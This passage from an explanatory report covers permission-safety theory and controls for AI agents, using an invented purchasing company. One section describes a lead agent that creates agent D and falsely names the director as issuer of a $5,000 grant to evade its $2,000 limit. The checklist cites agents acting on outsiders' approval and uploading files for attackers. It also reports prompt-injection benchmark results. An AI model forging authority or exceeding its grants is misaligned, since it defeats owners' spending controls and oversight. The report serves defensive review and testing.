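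Almost every useful system is unsafe by this definition, since the director can always give somebody a right. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing from the table the principals whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. To test the $2,000 limit, the reviewer removes the director and the security engineer, then checks whether Dana, the agents and the supplier can produce a right to order above $2,000 among themselves.

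Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They showed that a table of rights can simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Each square of the machine's memory tape becomes a principal, the symbol on the square becomes a right, and the commands reproduce the machine's moves. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another principal. The system leaks a certain right exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will reach that state.

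The proof depends on commands that create things. Without them, only finitely many tables are possible, so a program could in principle try them all. A cap on the number of agents therefore makes the question answerable, but in the worst case answering it would still take impractically long. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither is in the proof that the general question is undecidable.

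The result rules out a single method that works for every system. A company may still be able to answer the question for its own system, especially if it chooses rules that make the answer easy to find.

### Rules that make the answer easy to find

*Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with describing such a system, also in 1976. It became known as the take-grant model. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives its four rules for changing rights:

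- Take: a principal with a "take" right over another may acquire any right the other has.
- Grant: a principal with a "grant" right over another may give it any right that it has itself.
- Create: a principal may create a new principal or resource and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a principal may give up its rights over something.

No rule lets a principal create a right over an existing resource. Such rights can only pass along take and grant links, so a program can look for a suitable path instead of trying sequences of commands. This search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if agents may create any number of other agents.

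Principals at either end of these links can pass rights in both directions if they cooperate. A reviewer should therefore assume that any agent in a connected group can obtain whatever rights another member has. Bishop also describes a test for whether a right can be stolen, meaning obtained without any owner giving it away. A thief can succeed only by getting a take right over an owner. In the invented company, a saved login for the director's account would amount to a take right, because an agent that found it could do everything the director can.

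Real permission systems have more than four rules. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that an extended version of the model can find security flaws in existing systems. Bishop also cites a broader class of systems for which the safety question is decidable. In these systems, a child never has more rights than its parent, and no chain of creation leads back to the type of agent that started it. For example, if purchasing agents can create ordering agents, ordering agents cannot create purchasing agents, either directly or through other agents.

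The company meets both conditions as long as the permission system enforces attenuation and the ordering agents create nothing. If an agent may write grants wider than its own, the company loses this guarantee. It may still be able to prove that its particular rules are safe, but it can't count on a general method for doing so. If agents can also write new rules for making grants, the set of commands is no longer fixed, and a proof about the existing commands doesn't cover those added later.

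It is also easy to state the wrong property. *L3M* proves a limit on what any descendant of an agent can hold, but that limit is not simply the recorded grant at the root. Even the root's direct child can exceed that grant, because a child also receives access to items that belong to its parent, which the parent's recorded grant does not list. The purchasing agent's notes on suppliers' prices would be such an item, so the reviewer should include what agents produce as well as what the company gives them.

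### A leak in the purchasing example

Suppose the engineer makes the purchasing agent a lead agent before a busy month. It may now create ordering agents and write their grants without asking anyone. It still cannot change its own limit, and the payment service still rejects any order above $2,000 that it places. But it can get round the limit in three steps:

1. It creates ordering agent D.
2. It writes a grant that lets agent D spend $5,000 per order, and it enters the director as the issuer.
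3. Agent D orders a $4,800 printer.

The payment service traces agent D's delegation chain back to the director, finds a limit of $5,000 and accepts the order. The chain bypasses the purchasing agent, so the $2,000 limit on that agent's link never applies, and only the $10,000 monthly limit still holds. The overlay's soundness proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that recorded delegations are genuine.

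*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission creates another agent to take the forbidden action. Agent D is unlikely to object, since developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. If Dana asks for the printer by Friday, the lead agent may create agent D without malice, as a way to get the printer on time.

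To find the path, the reviewer takes out the director and the engineer, starts at the lead agent, and follows every change that its rights allow. The $2,000 limit has to become a right that a principal either has or lacks, here called "order-above-2000". In Harrison and colleagues' notation, the faulty command looks like this:

```
command commission(lead, new, account)
  if create-agents in (lead, account)
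  then
    create subject new
    enter order-above-2000 into (new, account)
end
```

The command tests whether the lead may create agents but not whether it has the right that it hands out. One more condition removes the path:

```
  if create-agents in (lead, account) and
     order-above-2000 in (lead, account)
```

With the director and the engineer removed from the table, no remaining principal has the right at the start. Only this command can add it, and only for a lead that already has it. So no agent can be the first to obtain the right, however many agents the lead creates.

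The changed permission system compares every new grant with the grant of the agent that wrote it, regardless of who that agent named as issuer. The lead agent can still create ordering agents on a busy day without waiting for the engineer. Wei and Xiong observe that early capability systems already had this difficulty, because it is easy to pass on a right but not to narrow it.

The proof covers only periods when no agent has an elevation. While the director's approval for a $3,500 printer is in force, the purchasing agent has a right to order above $2,000, and the new condition would let it pass that right to agent D. The temporary grant should therefore forbid further delegation, which the meta-permissions in *Intelligent AI Delegation* can do.

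### Testing the running system

Bishop calls a model "safe" if no sequence of permitted steps leads to a leak, and a system "secure" only if its model is safe and the software implements that model correctly. The company's graph could pass every test, but the system would not be secure if an old card number in a browser let agent A buy anything.

Watching the agents work is a limited test of the software. Suppose they place 140 orders in a month and none breaks a rule. If the orders were independent trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2%, because zero events in *n* trials give a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. The calculation also assumes that next month will resemble this one, which would stop being true once an attacker sent the agents a message. And if no agent has tried a forbidden operation, the log contains no evidence of whether the software would block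 it.

Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to measure the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the agent's behaviour. Their condition for preserving a policy's restrictions gives a way to define these effects. If α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) is everything the controls allow, in the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy allows, the unauthorised effects that remain are

*U* = α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) \ ⟦*P*⟧.

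A reviewer can rarely list all of *U*, but can look for members of it on a test copy of the system with a dummy supplier. Test requests might include an order for $2,001, an order after a grant has expired, a change of bank account, and two simultaneous orders that together exceed the balance. The reviewer should send these requests straight to the payment service and the other enforcement points, because a well-trained model asked to try them may refuse, which would hide any gap in enforcement.

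If three of ten forbidden operations succeed, all three count as failures, even if no agent has ever used them. The reviewer should also record the largest loss each could cause, since a changed bank account matters far more than an order one dollar over the limit.

Ordinary successful runs rarely include the events that break permission systems. Zhou and Zhang suggest deliberately causing them, for example by withdrawing a grant while an agent is retrying a request. They would separately count requests that the controls blocked, violations that went through, and permitted plans that the controls wrongly refused. Without the last count, a payment service could get a perfect score by refusing every order.

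### What enforcement outside the model has achieved

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. In its system, a model writes rules that limit which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines whether each revision widens what the rules allow and so needs approval.

The evaluation used two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. AgentDojo simulates banking, workplace chat, travel booking and office work, and ASB has ten other scenarios.

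| Benchmark and agent's model | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues found that Progent caused little or no loss of task success on ordinary tasks across the models, and that agents under attack completed more of their work with it than without it. Conseca's results, from a small test, were less favourable.

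GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist planted instructions much better on their own. Progent therefore prevents fewer attacks on these models, but it still stopped about nine in ten of those that would have succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. The 1% of attacks that still succeed on AgentDojo could matter because an attacker can keep trying, though a rule that blocks an attack once will block it again until the rule changes.

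These results do not depend on a careful user, since every widening was approved automatically in the main tests. When a person reviewed the rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone. The people in the approval studies were much less careful. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, but if Dana's agents handled 40 tasks a day with ten revisions each, she would face 24 requests daily.

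Shi and colleagues also left out two of the benchmark's attacks, which steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the information could simply falsify it. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, but a supplier could similarly use a message to persuade the purchasing agent to buy a more expensive toner that its grant covers.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools, so one permission covers a calendar whether the agent reaches it through a program or a web page. In a browser, the system hides forbidden parts of the page from the agent. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated it with GPT-5.4-mini on a simple game and a flight booking. An agent allowed to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event, and it could not see the credit card until the user permitted it. The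 researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves. The demonstration shows that the checks work in those cases, but it does not measure how many attacks they stop or how many tasks they cause to fail.

Two of the system's limitations would cause problems for the invented company. The system cannot directly express a condition such as "checkout under $200", so a designer must treat it as a separate resource. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one calendar event could later delete another on the same day. Sharma and Grossman say the biggest practical weakness is the descriptions that connect each web page or program to its resources, because they need constant maintenance and an error can block legitimate access or allow forbidden access.

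Zhou and Zhang's survey describes two more systems but gives no measurements for them. SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. MiniScope chooses permissions to fit a proposed plan and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent.

### What the checks cost to run

In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li measured how much their overlay slows down an existing permission system. They generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relations. They ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 set-ups on one machine with 16 GB of memory.

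| Measure | Result with the overlay |
|---|---|
| Median time for a check | Up to 1.32 times the original; under 7 milliseconds in every set-up |
| Mean time for a check | Up to 2.2 times the original |
| Median time to record a new delegation and session | 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds |
| Memory | 0.95 to 1.2 times the original |

The mean rose more than the median because a few checks in the larger set-ups were slow. A purchase can wait a few milliseconds, but slow checks might noticeably delay an agent that reads thousands of documents. A fifth of the overlay's operations also changed the graph, while the original system only answered checks, so the comparison probably makes the overlay look somewhat slower than it is. The figures exclude the work of drawing the graph and keeping it correct, which is likely to cost a small company more than the computing. With Progent, the company would also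 pay for calls to a language model.

### How good the evidence is

Progent, AC4A and the overlay were each tested by their own developers, who know best how to set up the system and also choose the tests. An outside test can give a very different result, as Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode did, though largely because their test was harder.

Benchmarks also leave out most of what goes wrong in a working company. They start with correct settings, whereas Anthropic's test environments failed because people had misconfigured them. Reports from real deployments include such mistakes but usually give no failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble.

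None of these studies compares organisations that have an explicit authority structure with organisations that don't. A simple comparison could mislead, since a company that draws an authority graph probably has better security staff anyway. A more informative study would have one large company introduce the structure one department at a time, in random order, and count improper purchases, wrongly refused orders and hours of staff time. If one order in 1,000 were improper, a department placing 140 orders a month would see one about every seven months, so the company would need many departments or would have to add deliberate test attempts.

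The evidence for an explicit structure therefore consists of proofs about models, benchmark results for individual controls, and known failures. It is enough to justify measures that take little effort, such as a spending limit in the payment service, but it is weaker support for an elaborate system that several people must maintain.

### A reviewer's checklist

The reviewer should go through these checks before the agents start work and again whenever the model, the tools or the grants change.

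| Check | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Try to create an agent with a wider grant than its creator's | The lead agent gave agent D a $5,000 limit |
| For each approval, confirm that the approver has authority over the resource | In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disabled its owner's mail access after an outsider confirmed the step |
| Test every boundary from the inside | Anthropic's test models could reach the internet although their prompts said they could not |
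| Follow one order through every credential and compare the limits at each step | Dana's $480 order for paper became a general right to place orders |
| Submit simultaneous orders that together exceed the balance | Two ordering agents with $6,000 each could spend $12,000 |
| Check what each approved destination lets an agent do | Claude Cowork could upload a user's files to an attacker's account at an approved address |
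| Withdraw a grant and look for another path to the same agent | The agents could keep buying through Omar after Dana deleted her link |
| Cut the connection during an order, withdraw the grant, and see whether the agent tries again | A retry of Dana's toner order would have been a new, unauthorised purchase |
| Pick an old order and name the agent, the person and the grant behind it | An agent that logged in as Dana left records that looked normal |
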